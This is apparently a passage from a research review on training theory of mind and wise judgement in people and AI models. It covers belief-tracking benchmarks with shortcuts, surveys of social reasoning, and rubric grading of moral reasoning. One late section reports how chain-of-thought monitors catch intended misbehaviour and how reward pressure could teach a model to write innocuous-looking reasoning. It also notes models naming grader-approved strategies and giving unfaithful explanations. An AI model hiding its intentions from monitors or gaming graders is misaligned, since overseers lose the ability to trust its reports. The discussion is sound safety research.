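### Training models on stories about beliefs

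Language models can get far more feedback than married couples. Researchers can give a model thousands of short stories about who knows what, ask it questions about them, and reward it for each correct answer. Many of the stories resemble the one about Vicki's violin. A first-order question is "Where does Vicki think the violin is?" and a second-order question is "Where does her sister think Vicki thinks it is?" Higher-order questions add further layers of belief.

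Early results looked impressive. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning improved performance by about 40 per cent on Hi-ToM, a set of stories with questions up to the fourth order. A very small model went from 24 to 86 per cent on fourth-order questions, although it was trained only on questions up to the third order.

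Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found a similar improvement but had doubts about it. They trained copies of a small model on different combinations of three sets of stories and conversations. The copy trained only on Hi-ToM, again up to the third order, produced strange results.

| Accuracy on Hi-ToM | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
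|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| After training | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

A model that had learned to track beliefs should do worse at tracking four than one. This model did best on the most complicated questions, which suggests that it was answering them some other way.

The training also failed to transfer. On OpenToM, a set of stories kept out of the training, the trained models scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, while the untrained model scored 59.2. Training did not help even with a new type of question about familiar material. After training on conversations from FANToM, one model correctly answered over 90 per cent of questions of the type used in training. But when it had to list all the characters who knew a certain fact or could answer a certain question, it scored 41 per cent, slightly below its 43 per cent before training.

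Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a likely explanation. If a Hi-ToM question asks where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, the answer is nearly always where the beans were when Nathan left the room, so one can ignore Emma and Jack. This rule gives the right answer to 95 per cent of Hi-ToM questions, and to 99 per cent of third- and fourth-order questions. Four of the eight popular datasets they examined had shortcuts, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. The failure to transfer may therefore be due more to the training stories than to the training method.

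Zhong and colleagues then trained models on four datasets in which they had found no shortcuts. On OpenToM, reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised a small model's accuracy from 46 to 89 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a model trained to imitate correct answers. They report that reinforcement learning also generalised better to unfamiliar datasets and higher-order questions. When they trained another model on a dataset with shortcuts, its accuracy on that dataset rose from about 50 to over 93 per cent, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 38.5 to below 33. So feedback can teach a model something about tracking beliefs, but only if the model has no easier way to answer the questions.

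Models can also infer a belief correctly but fail to use it. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Noor, who fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte. While she is busy, a coworker swaps it for almond milk. A model might recognise that Noor still believes the pitcher contains oat milk but wrongly predict that she will replace it. Oh and colleagues trained models to write a short rule before answering, such as "if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it". These models averaged 74.2 per cent, compared with 67.0 for models trained to reason freely and 45.5 for untrained ones.

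For the two largest models, however, the advantage over free reasoning was more than ten points on Hi-ToM and ToMi but less than five on the other two datasets. According to Zhong and colleagues, both Hi-ToM and ToMi have shortcuts. Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward didn't check whether the rules were sensible and that the results may not carry over to more natural settings.

### Questions without a person to ask

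*ToMAS* (2026) observes that rewards for training social reasoning come from environments researchers construct rather than from failures they have observed. In a story, the author decides what a character such as Noor knows, and nobody can ask her. That hardly matters when her belief follows logically from what she saw, but it matters more when the question is why she resents her coworker.

Newer tests ask many questions of the second kind. *ZenGen* (2026) introduces SoMBench, a set of 3,481 questions on topics including beliefs, desires, negotiation, deception and social norms. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 4.8, got 72 per cent right. The models averaged 94 per cent on questions with a single correct option but 56 per cent on those where they had to select every correct option. They may often notice one of a character's motives and miss the rest. These figures are approximate because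 the paper's averages are inconsistent. Those by type of question imply an overall average of about 69 per cent, and those by length of story imply about 59.

The best model scored 72 per cent on a test where about half the questions are rewritten versions, which the researchers selected partly because models got them wrong. *AwarenessBench* (2026) similarly drops any theory-of-mind question that three older models all answered correctly. Choosing questions this way keeps the tests useful as models improve, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how well models understand people in general.

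An AI model drafted the answers in SoMBench, and 15 students with backgrounds in psychology checked them. At least two students reviewed each question and tried to answer it before seeing the official answer. Automated judges decide whether responses to open-ended questions pass. This careful procedure establishes only what informed readers agree a fictional character would think or feel. About a fifth of the questions concern social norms, including conflicts such as honesty against politeness. Reviewers from a culture that values bluntness might choose different answers without misunderstanding the characters.

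The ZenGen team also trained its own models, basing the reward on fixed answers where they existed and on a judge's scores otherwise. One of these models had the highest average score of the models compared on five tests of social reasoning. However, some of the training material imitated the format and reasoning of existing tests, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do with real people.

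### Predicting groups and predicting individuals

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) recommends testing models on surveys because researchers already know how each group answered. For example, *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) includes a survey in which 59.4 per cent of people in the American Midwest favoured the death penalty for murder. A model that predicted 70 per cent would be off by about 11 points, whatever the grader thought of the death penalty.

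In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained a model on more than 12 million published survey results for groups in about 40 European countries. The model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84 per cent of the time on the kinds of survey it was trained on. A statistical model based on demographics was right 77 per cent of the time, so a model can achieve much of this accuracy with little insight into anyone's mind. Two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, did as well as Imam's specialised model on these surveys, and general-purpose models outperformed it on new questions. Imam works for the company that built the specialised model, but the company has little reason to exaggerate how well its competitors do.

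A model trained on millions of survey results predicted people's views about as accurately as general-purpose models did. This is the best evidence so far that different learners converge when they predict other people's views. The models might still make different mistakes, since two forecasters can be right equally often but about different groups.

Predicting an individual is harder. Someone who knows only that her neighbour lives in the Midwest should guess that he favours the death penalty, and she will be wrong about 41 per cent of the time. To do better, she needs to know something about him in particular. Lees and Young cite research suggesting that how accurately one person understands another depends less on a general ability than on their relationship. If that is right, a woman who always knows what her sister is thinking may be no better than anyone else at understanding her new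 boss, and practice with one person will help her only a little with the next.

We should therefore expect convergence mainly where learners make many predictions and regularly find out what people actually thought, as pollsters do. Under those conditions, predicting what others think works like calibration. People get much weaker feedback in most of their private lives. A man can misjudge his wife's opinions for ten years without either of them noticing, and trying harder to imagine her point of view probably won't help him much. He would learn more by asking her, but he would have to ask without any sense that his guesses were wrong.

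## Choosing an approach and balancing interests

Suppose a man asks his wife whether she wants to move abroad for his new job, and she says no. He knows what she thinks, but he still has to decide what to do. He could follow a rule, such as never moving against a partner's wishes, or weigh the pros and cons, or imagine how each choice might turn out. These methods may give different answers, so he has to judge which one suits the situation. He also has to decide how much her wishes should count against his own.

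In Johnson and colleagues' terms, a person needs context adaptability to choose a method and viewpoint balancing to weigh someone else's wishes against their own. Feedback can teach much of context adaptability but only part of viewpoint balancing.

### The value of a strategy

Johnson and colleagues don't give a formula for choosing between strategies, but research on metareasoning (reasoning about how to reason) does. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose choosing the strategy with the highest value, where

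value = expected utility of the outcome − (opportunity cost per minute × expected time).

Utility is how good an outcome is by the reasoner's own standards. She doesn't know what the outcome will be, so she averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The opportunity cost is what she could have gained by spending the minute on something else. Lieder and Griffiths assume that the main downside of thinking is the time it takes.

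Suppose Daphne, the cardiologist, can spend a minute diagnosing an unusual patient by herself, with a 60 per cent chance of being right. If she spends ten minutes with a colleague, her chance rises to 85 per cent. She values a correct diagnosis at 100 points and a wrong one at 0.

| | Trust her own judgement | Consult the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day (a minute is worth 2 points) | 60 − 2 = 58 | 85 − 20 = 65 |
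| Busy day (a minute is worth 4 points) | 60 − 4 = 56 | 85 − 40 = 45 |

She should consult her colleague on the quiet day but not on the busy one. For an ordinary patient, whom she would diagnose correctly 95 per cent of the time, she shouldn't consult anyone even on the quiet day, because a perfect answer from the colleague would be worth only 80 points and her own judgement 93.

But this calculation takes time too. Daphne would need a strategy for doing it, another for choosing that strategy, and so on. In *The importance of learning when making inferences*, Rieskamp (2008) raises this regress as a problem for the idea that people weigh the drawbacks of strategies against their benefits. He adds that they would have to measure money, accuracy, effort and time on a single scale.

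Lieder and Griffiths answer the first objection by suggesting that people learn a shortcut. From past cases, a person learns to use a few easily noticed features of a problem to predict how well and how quickly each strategy will work. Daphne might notice how strange the symptoms are, whether her colleague has treated the patient before, and how full the waiting room is. Lieder and Griffiths estimate that the brain could use such features to choose a strategy within a fraction of a second. If they are right, context adaptability consists largely of noticing the right features and having learned what those features predict.

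### Learning from rewards

*SSL* (Rieskamp and Otto, 2006) describes an earlier, simpler theory of how people learn which strategy to use. Each strategy has a score, which rises when using it brings a gain and falls when it brings a loss. The chance of choosing a strategy is its share of the total score. If one strategy has a score of 30 and another has 10, a person will choose the first 75 per cent of the time. If using the second then brings a gain of 20, the chances become equal.

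In one of Rieskamp and Otto's experiments, people made 168 choices between two investments and learned after each one whether they were right. They could look only at the most reliable piece of information that favoured one investment, or they could weigh all the information together. The quick rule worked better for one group and the thorough method for the other. According to Lieder and Griffiths, the suitable strategy led to positive feedback 92 per cent of the time and the unsuitable one 58 per cent. Each group gradually moved towards the strategy that suited its problems.

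People seem to need this experience even when they could work out the answer in advance. Rieskamp reanalysed an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks in which 24 people guessed which of two shares would do better. They earned 7 pence for a correct guess and could buy up to six pieces of information for a penny each. Buying all six would leave at most 1 pence, whereas tossing a coin would earn 3.5 pence on average. Even so, Rieskamp estimated that the average participant began with a slight preference for combining the information over using the quick rule. Participants came to favour the quick rule with experience.

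But context adaptability requires learning when to use each strategy, not just which one works best on average. Daphne has to learn when to consult her colleague, and she would be a poor doctor if she learned to consult him about every patient or about none.

Lieder and Griffiths tested whether people can learn to choose a method that suits the problem. They taught 100 people two methods of sorting lists of numbers. One is fast for short lists and for lists that are nearly in order, while the other is better for long lists that are nearly in reverse order. After 11 practice lists, participants said which method they would use for new lists, many of them much longer than the practice lists. Eighty-three per cent of participants chose the second method more often for the lists it suited than for the others. Their model predicted that about 70 per cent would do so, and theories in which people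 learn only what works on average predicted that participants would generally fail to.

Rieskamp and Otto's simpler theory fit their own investment experiment better than Lieder and Griffiths' model. This isn't surprising, since each group faced only one kind of problem and had little reason to look for differences between problems. People may use the simpler method when it is good enough.

People can also learn how much to think. In another of Lieder and Griffiths' experiments, participants chose between gambles under time pressure, and studying the gambles took more time than it was worth. The share of problems they examined at all fell from 37 to 19 per cent, and they earned more per second. When the researchers changed the rewards in a further experiment so that careful thought about small gambles became worthwhile, the share of small gambles that participants examined rose from 49 to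 59 per cent.

### Same predictions, different choices

These experiments support the claim that feedback can train context adaptability, at least for simple tasks with quick results. They also suggest that learners converge. But the researchers paid everyone for the same thing, so the participants had little reason to disagree about which outcomes were good, whereas people outside the laboratory judge outcomes by their own preferences.

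Suppose Daphne works beside another cardiologist who has seen the same cases and makes the same predictions. He expects to diagnose correctly 60 per cent of the time alone, in one minute, and 85 per cent of the time with help, in ten. He also agrees that on a busy day a minute is worth 4 points to the patients in the waiting room. But he values a correct diagnosis for the patient in front of him at 200 points, where Daphne values it at 100. For him, trusting his own judgement is worth 120 − 4 = 116 points and consulting the colleague is worth 170 − 40 = 130, so he consults the colleague even though Daphne doesn't.

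Test results could change the doctors' predictions. If the colleague's help turned out to raise accuracy to only 70 per cent, the second doctor would have reason to rely on his own judgement on busy days, as Daphne already does. But no test result could show how much a correct diagnosis is worth compared with a shorter wait for ten other patients, or how large the penalty for a wrong one should be. The opportunity cost also involves values, because it depends on what else the doctor could achieve with her time and how much she cares about it.

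The disagreement matters only when the strategies are fairly close or when one is better in one respect and worse in another. If consulting the colleague were both quicker and more accurate, both doctors would do it. Learners should therefore come to agree on their predictions about strategies, and often on which strategies are never worth using, but they may still choose differently among the rest.

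### Kind and wicked environments

Convergence on predictions also requires good feedback. Robin Hogarth, who studied intuition, divided learning settings into kind and wicked ones. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains that feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind setting, but missing or biased in a wicked one. Weather forecasting is a kind setting, but running a restaurant may be a wicked one if the owner judges her cooking by what her regular customers say, since those who disliked it haven't come back.

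Biased feedback can be worse than none. The restaurant owner will become more confident with every compliment, but even after twenty years she may have learned mostly from unrepresentative customers.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. First, the environment must be predictable enough, with stable connections between signs a person can observe and what happens next. Second, the person must have had a good opportunity to learn those connections through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The paper is useful partly because Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival schools, one known for studying the errors of intuition and the other for its successes.

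An environment can be predictable even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but some ways of playing reliably improve her chances. By contrast, Collins, in *Expertise*, describes the stock market as having few useful signs, because prices should already reflect public information. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, since people without real skill don't recognize the limits of their knowledge. A person who quickly senses which approach suits a problem is relying on intuition, so the same conditions should apply to context adaptability.

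Diagnosis meets both conditions fairly well. Diseases produce similar symptoms in different people, a cardiologist sees hundreds of patients, and tests often show whether she was right. But she may never hear about a patient who got worse and went to another hospital. A hospital could make her environment kinder by telling her what happened to such patients. Her intuition is also less trustworthy for a patient unlike any she has treated, because she hasn't had the chance to learn what his symptoms predict.

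Some parts of handling a family quarrel are easier to learn than others. Willa, who advised her children to compromise over money, has known them all their lives and can see within minutes whether a remark calms or angers them, so she has probably become quite good at ending arguments. It is much harder for her to learn how her advice affects their relationship, because serious quarrels are rare and a resentful son may hide his feelings to spare her. If she takes each peaceful evening as proof that her advice was good, she may learn to stop arguments without settling them.

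A one-off policy decision is worse still. Suppose a city council has to decide whether to replace two old hospitals with one large new one. Councillors may face this choice once in their careers. Many will have left office before the main results arrive, and nobody will see what would have happened if the old hospitals had stayed open. Even if hospital closures and patients' health are connected in regular ways, a councillor has had almost no opportunity to learn this from experience.

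She can do better by dividing the decision into questions that other people have faced many times. Engineers can compare their estimates of building costs with the final bills, and ambulance services can measure journey times. For these parts of the decision, the council can draw on the judgement of people who have learned from clearer feedback. But the engineers can't tell the council how many minutes of extra travel for people in distant villages would be justified by better surgery.

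### Compromise or court

That last question calls for viewpoint balancing, which is easier to examine with numbers. Suppose Willa's daughter lent her brother money, and he now claims it was a gift. They could compromise, with the brother repaying part of it, or the daughter could take him to court. Willa scores each option from 0 to 10 on how fairly it divides the money and how well it preserves the relationship. She gives compromise 4 for fairness and 9 for the relationship, and she gives court 8 for fairness and 2 for the relationship.

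To reach a decision, she has to combine the scores. Let *w* be the share of the total weight that she gives to the relationship, so that fairness gets the rest, 1 − *w*. The totals are

compromise: 4(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 4 + 5*w*

legal fight: 8(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 8 − 6*w*.

They are equal when 11*w* = 4, so the better choice changes at *w* = 4/11, or about 0.36.

| Weight on the relationship | Compromise | Legal fight |
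|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 4/11 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Two judges of the quarrel could give the relationship different weights, one 0.3 and the other 0.5. Both have asked the brother and sister what they want, and both predict their reactions perfectly. They agree on all four scores, yet the first recommends going to court and the second compromise. Better perspective-taking can't settle their disagreement, because neither has misunderstood anybody. A teacher who graded their answers with a rubric would have to favour one weight over the other, perhaps without noticing.

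The example oversimplifies the problem. The scores for fairness aren't simply facts, since judges may disagree about whether a promise between siblings should bind them as strongly as a contract. And if money and affection are incommensurable, as Johnson and colleagues hold, there is no exact weight for Willa to find. She will still have to choose, and her choice will show roughly how she ranked the two, but feedback would have even less to correct.

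A skilled adviser can sometimes avoid the disagreement by finding another option. Suppose a mediator could get the daughter most of her money without a public fight, which would score 7 for fairness and 8 for the relationship. Its total is 7 + *w*, or 7.3 for the first judge and 7.5 for the second. Both now prefer it to the other two options, as would anyone whose weight on the relationship lies between 1/7 and 3/4. People with different values could therefore agree that this adviser was good at her job. They would disagree again only when she could not find such an option.

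### Rational or reasonable?

People also have different ideas of what good judgement is. In economics, a rational person chooses whatever best satisfies her own preferences. In law, a reasonable person also takes account of other people's interests and the circumstances. *Folk standards of sound judgment* (Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues, 2020) examines whether ordinary people make the same distinction or use "rational" and "reasonable" interchangeably.

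They first looked at language. From more than five billion words of online news, they took the 100 nouns that most often followed "rational" and the 100 that most often followed "reasonable". Coders who didn't know the hypothesis classified 33 per cent of the "rational" nouns as abstract or about the individual, compared with 6 per cent of the "reasonable" nouns. They classified 4 per cent of the "rational" nouns and 40 per cent of the "reasonable" nouns as being about social or other circumstances. The researchers found a similar contrast in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian.

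They then used games in which one person's gain can be another's loss. In the Dictator Game, a player decides how much of $10 to give to a stranger, who has no say. Participants expected a reasonable player to give 7 to 20 per cent more than a rational one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Of 387 predictions about a reasonable player, 303 were for cooperation. For a rational player, 190 were for cooperation and 197 for betrayal.

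Participants distinguished between "reasonable" and "kind". When a player had cooperated but her partner had betrayed her, participants thought it reasonable but not kind for her to stop cooperating in the next round.

Across economic games, negotiations, legal disputes and management decisions, participants also generally preferred a rational agent to act for them and a reasonable agent to act for the other party. This is evidence that people apply different standards in different situations, but self-interest could also explain it. Someone who wants her own lawyer to be rational and her opponent's to be reasonable may be trying to win the case, whether or not she is adapting to the context.

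The distinction also appears outside North America. Grossmann and colleagues repeated the Dictator Game with about 600 people in Pakistan, including bankers, street merchants and villagers who relied mostly on barter. Participants again expected reasonable people to give more than rational people. The difference was clear among merchants and villagers but weaker, and not statistically significant, among bankers. More educated participants tended to expect a reasonable person to behave more like a rational one, so what people call reasonable may depend partly on their schooling.

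Much of this evidence concerns words and expectations, but reminding people of a standard also seems to slightly change the weight they give to a stranger's interests in their own choices. In one experiment, 1,116 people recalled either a reasonable or a rational action of their own and then played the Dictator Game. Those who recalled a reasonable action offered an average of $4.28, and those who recalled a rational one offered $3.96. About 71 per cent of the first group and 65 per cent of the second offered at least half.

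A later set of studies, *The reasonable, the rational, and the good*, tested whether the standard also depends on the kind of problem. The samples included 2,130 people in English-speaking Western countries and 697 in China. Participants preferred rational judgement for roles with well-defined tasks and reasonable judgement for roles that require interpretation. By that standard, rational judgement suits calculating taxes better than mediating a family dispute.

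This makes the choice of strategy depend on values in another way. *Metajudgment*, a review of such beliefs about good judgement, argues that they guide people's choice of reasoning strategies. If so, two people could notice the same features of a quarrel and still reason about it differently, because one thinks good judgement means getting the best result for her client and the other thinks it means finding terms everyone can accept. Experience can teach each of them to meet her own standard without necessarily leading them to share one.

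### Mistakes that feedback can correct

The best reply is that few real disputes are like the one between the two perfectly informed judges. When people balance interests badly, it may usually be because they overlooked somebody or misjudged what would happen, and both are factual mistakes. If so, feedback could correct most bad balancing without anyone having to agree on how much each interest should count.

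In the quarrel over the loan, such a correction can change the recommendation. Suppose the second judge, who gives the relationship a weight of 0.5, has seen many families go to court, and most made up within a year. She raises the legal fight's score for the relationship from 2 to 6. This raises its total from 5.0 to 7.0, above the 6.5 for compromise. She now recommends court, although her values haven't changed.

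Noticing an overlooked interest can have the same effect. Suppose the first judge, who favoured court, learns that the siblings' children are close friends and would lose touch during a legal fight. On the children's interests, compromise scores 8 and court scores 1. If he gives these interests a fifth of the total weight and reduces his other weights in proportion, compromise scores 6.0 overall and court about 5.2. He would change his mind even if he gave them only a tenth, so someone who gave the children's interests much less weight than he did could reach the same conclusion.

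The reply is persuasive for disputes like this one, where people care about roughly the same things and have missed something important. No one knows how many disputes are like this. To find out, researchers would have to give people on both sides of real disagreements the same facts and count how many still disagreed. None of the experiments on strategy selection or on rationality and reasonableness did this.

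The reply also works less well in wicked environments. The people whose interests are most overlooked are often those least able to complain, so their feedback is more likely to be missing. A judge is likely to hear from a brother who feels cheated, but not from small children who don't know why they no longer see their cousins. A council that closes a village's hospital may hear from the residents with cars and the time to attend meetings, and conclude that everyone else is content.

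## Training and testing these skills in AI models

Developers can include easily overlooked people, such as the small children in the family quarrel, in any number of practice cases and reward an AI model for noticing them. But they have to decide what the model should notice and what it should do about it. Proposals for training wise reasoning as a whole depend much more on somebody's judgement than training in calibration or belief tracking, where developers can reward a model for matching known answers.

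### Rewarding the choice of strategy

Johnson and colleagues suggest two changes to the usual training. In the first, the model learns to choose a strategy, for example by identifying when it should be intellectually humble, and then learns to carry it out. In the second, the model reads a test case, produces both a metacognitive strategy and an answer, and earns a reward only if the combination is correct.

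Suppose developers used Daphne's patient as a case. In the two-step version, the model would read about the symptoms and the junior colleague, and earn a reward for choosing to consult him. It would then practise consulting, including deciding what to ask and whether to accept the reply. In the other version, it would have to name consultation as its strategy and give the right diagnosis.

Someone has to decide whether consulting was the correct choice. Johnson and colleagues suggest comparing the model's choice with what a wise human would do, or judging whether its explanation for the choice is acceptable. There is no external criterion for who is wise, so developers would first have to choose the wise humans, and two companies might choose very different ones. The model can also give an acceptable explanation that isn't the real reason for its choice.

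In medicine, outcomes could sometimes replace the wise human as the standard for judging a model's choices. Developers could have a model diagnose a thousand patients whose conditions they already know, once alone and once with a colleague's notes, and record which kinds of patient the notes helped it diagnose. Consulting would be the right choice wherever it improved accuracy enough to justify the time. Developers would still have to decide how much improvement was enough, but not whether consulting looked wise. This wouldn't work for advice like Willa's, because family quarrels don't have known answers to check against.

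Rewarding a model only when both its diagnosis and its named strategy are correct can teach it to name whichever strategy its graders approve. Suppose it diagnoses 60 per cent of patients correctly and names the approved strategy half the time, whether or not the diagnosis is right, so it earns the reward in 30 per cent of cases. Learning to always name the approved strategy would double that to 60 per cent without improving its diagnoses. It could exceed 60 per cent only by diagnosing more patients correctly, so the method does put some pressure on the real skill.

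Johnson and colleagues propose rewarding the strategy because a model rewarded only for its answers might imitate wise decisions without being wise. But a stated strategy is also an output, so a model could learn to imitate a wise person's explanation of a decision as well as the decision itself.

### Changing the architecture

Johnson and colleagues also suspect that the design of current models may be the obstacle. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adds it to the text so far, and runs again on the longer text. Within each run, later layers of the network send nothing back to earlier ones, and the model doesn't explicitly plan ahead. The researchers acknowledge that models still do some planning, such as preparing a rhyme in a poem. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can also check that reasoning and correct it, despite this design.

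Their suggested additions include checkpoints where the model would pause to estimate its uncertainty and check whether its answer agrees with its earlier ones. If its confidence fell below a threshold, it would try again or look for outside verification. Developers would use cases with known answers to measure how often the model is right at each level of confidence. But they would have to choose the threshold themselves, perhaps 95 per cent for a drug dose and 60 per cent for a film recommendation.

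Another idea is to give each source of information a reliability score based partly on its past accuracy and its publisher's credibility. The score would fall when the source led the model into errors or contradictions. Suppose a model starts by treating a medical website as if it had been right 8 times out of 10, then finds three errors in the next four claims it checks. The record becomes 9 out of 14, so the site's reliability falls from 80 to about 64 per cent. This correction works only if someone can check the claims. Credibility scores could also reward prestige, and a penalty for contradictions could lower the score of the one source that is right when the rest are wrong.

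A third suggestion is to require several independent models to agree on an important answer before giving it, or to require the answer to survive a debate with models trained to attack it. This is attractive for questions like Willa's, because nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. But several models can agree on a mistake. The method also depends on each model responding to the others' arguments, not just to how many of them disagree.

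### How models respond to disagreement

According to Johnson and colleagues, current models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they have a poor grasp of their goals, their capabilities and the strength of their evidence. The studies they cite date from 2024 and 2025, and newer results only partly support these claims. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a leading model of 2026, greatly overestimated how many open conjectures it could settle. But the best models on ConfidenceBench were slightly too cautious about questions they had no way to answer.

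*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) tested how 35 AI models revise their opinions. Its 130 cases came from medical diagnosis, code review, statistics and two other fields, and 100 of them were designed to have no single right answer. Each model first analysed a case alone and stated its confidence in five claims. It then reviewed its analysis using a checklist, with steps such as giving the best argument against the claim it was most confident about. Finally, it received eight other models' analyses and a summary of the majority view, and could revise its own analysis again.

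In a trial, five models revised an average of 37 per cent of their claims when given a general request to review the analysis, and 96 per cent when given the checklist. Models can evidently reconsider when told how. But a reasoner who changes nearly everything whenever asked may only be complying, and this habit would make Daphne a worse doctor.

Abtahi and colleagues' main conclusion is that larger models are better at evaluating reasoning but not at controlling their own. They use "control" to mean adjusting one's strategy and resisting unjustified pressure. Their scores for OpenAI's models don't fit this conclusion well.

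| Model | Evaluation | Control | Articulation | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 | 55.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 | 63.3 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 | 70.6 | 53.7 |

Control scores rise at every step, as evaluation scores do. The two also rise and fall together across most models in Google's Gemma family. AI judges gave both scores, so the scores may largely reflect the same thing, such as how well a model writes.

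The last two columns show a clearer gap. Articulation measures how well a model explains its reasoning and is scored mainly by AI judges. Updating is scored by fixed rules, such as whether the model's confidence changes in proportion to the disagreement it meets. GPT-5.4 scored about 15 points higher than the smallest model on articulation, but half a point lower on updating. We would expect this if training rewarded good explanations more than good revisions. However, the results cover only four models from one family, and the paper doesn't compare different kinds of training.

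Another weakness is that the updating score can penalize a model for disagreeing with other models about questions the researchers made ambiguous on purpose. For these cases, which have no right answer, the score partly measured whether a model's confidence moved closer to the majority view of 28 mid-sized models. Three stronger models then checked the majority view on all 650 claims and found it wrong on 43.

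A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence, because it used 30 cases with known answers. The researchers kept the other models' arguments the same but reversed the figures for how confident the majority was. Among the 11 models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5's score changed by only 0.2 points, while Mistral Small 3.1's changed by 11.6. Mistral Small 3.1 seems to have followed the figures more than the arguments, and in a debate among models like it, most would simply follow the majority.

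In this experiment, models that justified their revisions by citing particular arguments tended to resist the false figures, while those that wrote that most analysts agreed tended to follow them (correlation −0.82). Only 11 models were tested, so the size of this relationship is very uncertain, but it suggests that the wording of a model's reasoning can sometimes be a sign of skill. That may stop being true if developers start to reward particular wording.

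### Rewarding what a model writes about its reasoning

Most recent models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. This passage may not describe what produced the answer, so reading it may not reveal which strategy the model chose. Johnson and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic, as evidence that models' explanations can be unfaithful to their underlying reasoning.

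Researchers can detect some omissions by adding a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but never mentions the hint, its explanation has left out something important. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another method, in which researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

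Rewarding the chain of thought could make this worse. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that the chain of thought may contain information that training rewards a model for leaving out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. An automated monitor can read it and flag anything suspicious. But if trainers rewarded humble-looking reasoning, a model could learn to write humbly regardless of what it was about to do, and the monitor would have less evidence of misbehavior.

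For this reason, some developers try to hide the chain of thought from their graders. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders don't see it during reinforcement learning. But Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines an OpenAI report that graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought during some of its recent models' training. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

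OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* adds that reinforcement learning at the scale of today's leading models doesn't seem to make them meaningfully harder to monitor. This is reassuring about ordinary training, but it is weaker evidence about training that deliberately rewards one way of reasoning in the chain of thought, as a developer might do to teach metacognitive strategies.

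Developers therefore have a reason to grade the chain of thought when teaching metacognition, but doing so conflicts with using it to monitor the model. They could avoid most of this conflict by asking the model to name its strategy in its final answer and grading only that answer. Damani and colleagues' calibration reward similarly scored the model's stated confidence and not the reasoning behind it. Developers could also reward actions, such as asking for a missing fact or declining to answer.

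A model might still report a strategy it didn't use, but tests can catch some of these mismatches. For example, if a model reports relying on the junior colleague's notes, changing an important fact in those notes should change its diagnosis.

### Grading moral reasoning with a rubric

When a case has no right answer to check against, researchers often grade responses with a rubric. *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, is the largest example for moral reasoning, with 1,000 moral dilemmas. A group of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for them, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something very harmful to the response, to +3, for something essential. An AI judge checks whether a model's reasoning meets each criterion. An average rubric has 23 criteria with weights averaging a little over 2, so an essential criterion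 is worth about 6 per cent of the total.

The models tested satisfied an average of 81.1 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful recommendations, but only 47.9 per cent of those for logical process, which cover integrating different moral considerations and making reasonable trade-offs. (The paper's text gives 41.5 per cent, but its table and Scale AI, which worked on the benchmark, give 47.9.) Logical process is the part of the test closest to viewpoint balancing.

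The low scores don't necessarily indicate bad reasoning. Chiu and colleagues asked one group of experts to write high-quality reasoning about 30 of the dilemmas, and another group to write equally good reasoning for the opposite conclusions. Their answers averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Evidently, a thoughtful person writing 500 words leaves out many things that another considers important.

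The similarity of those two averages is some evidence that the rubrics don't favour one verdict. If they did, the experts who argued for that verdict should have scored higher. The comparison covered only 30 dilemmas, so it could have missed a small bias, and it couldn't have detected one that both groups of philosophers shared.

Length also affects the scores. In every family of models that Chiu and colleagues compared, a small or mid-sized model scored higher than the largest one, apparently because it wrote out more reasoning and so mentioned more of the listed items. When they corrected for length, the largest model came first in all but one family. Length is also a problem when raters score people's written reflections.

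Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underestimates the models because it scores their answers against experts' lists of everything a good answer should consider. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists too, those by three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the experts' items, although the same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68 to 72.

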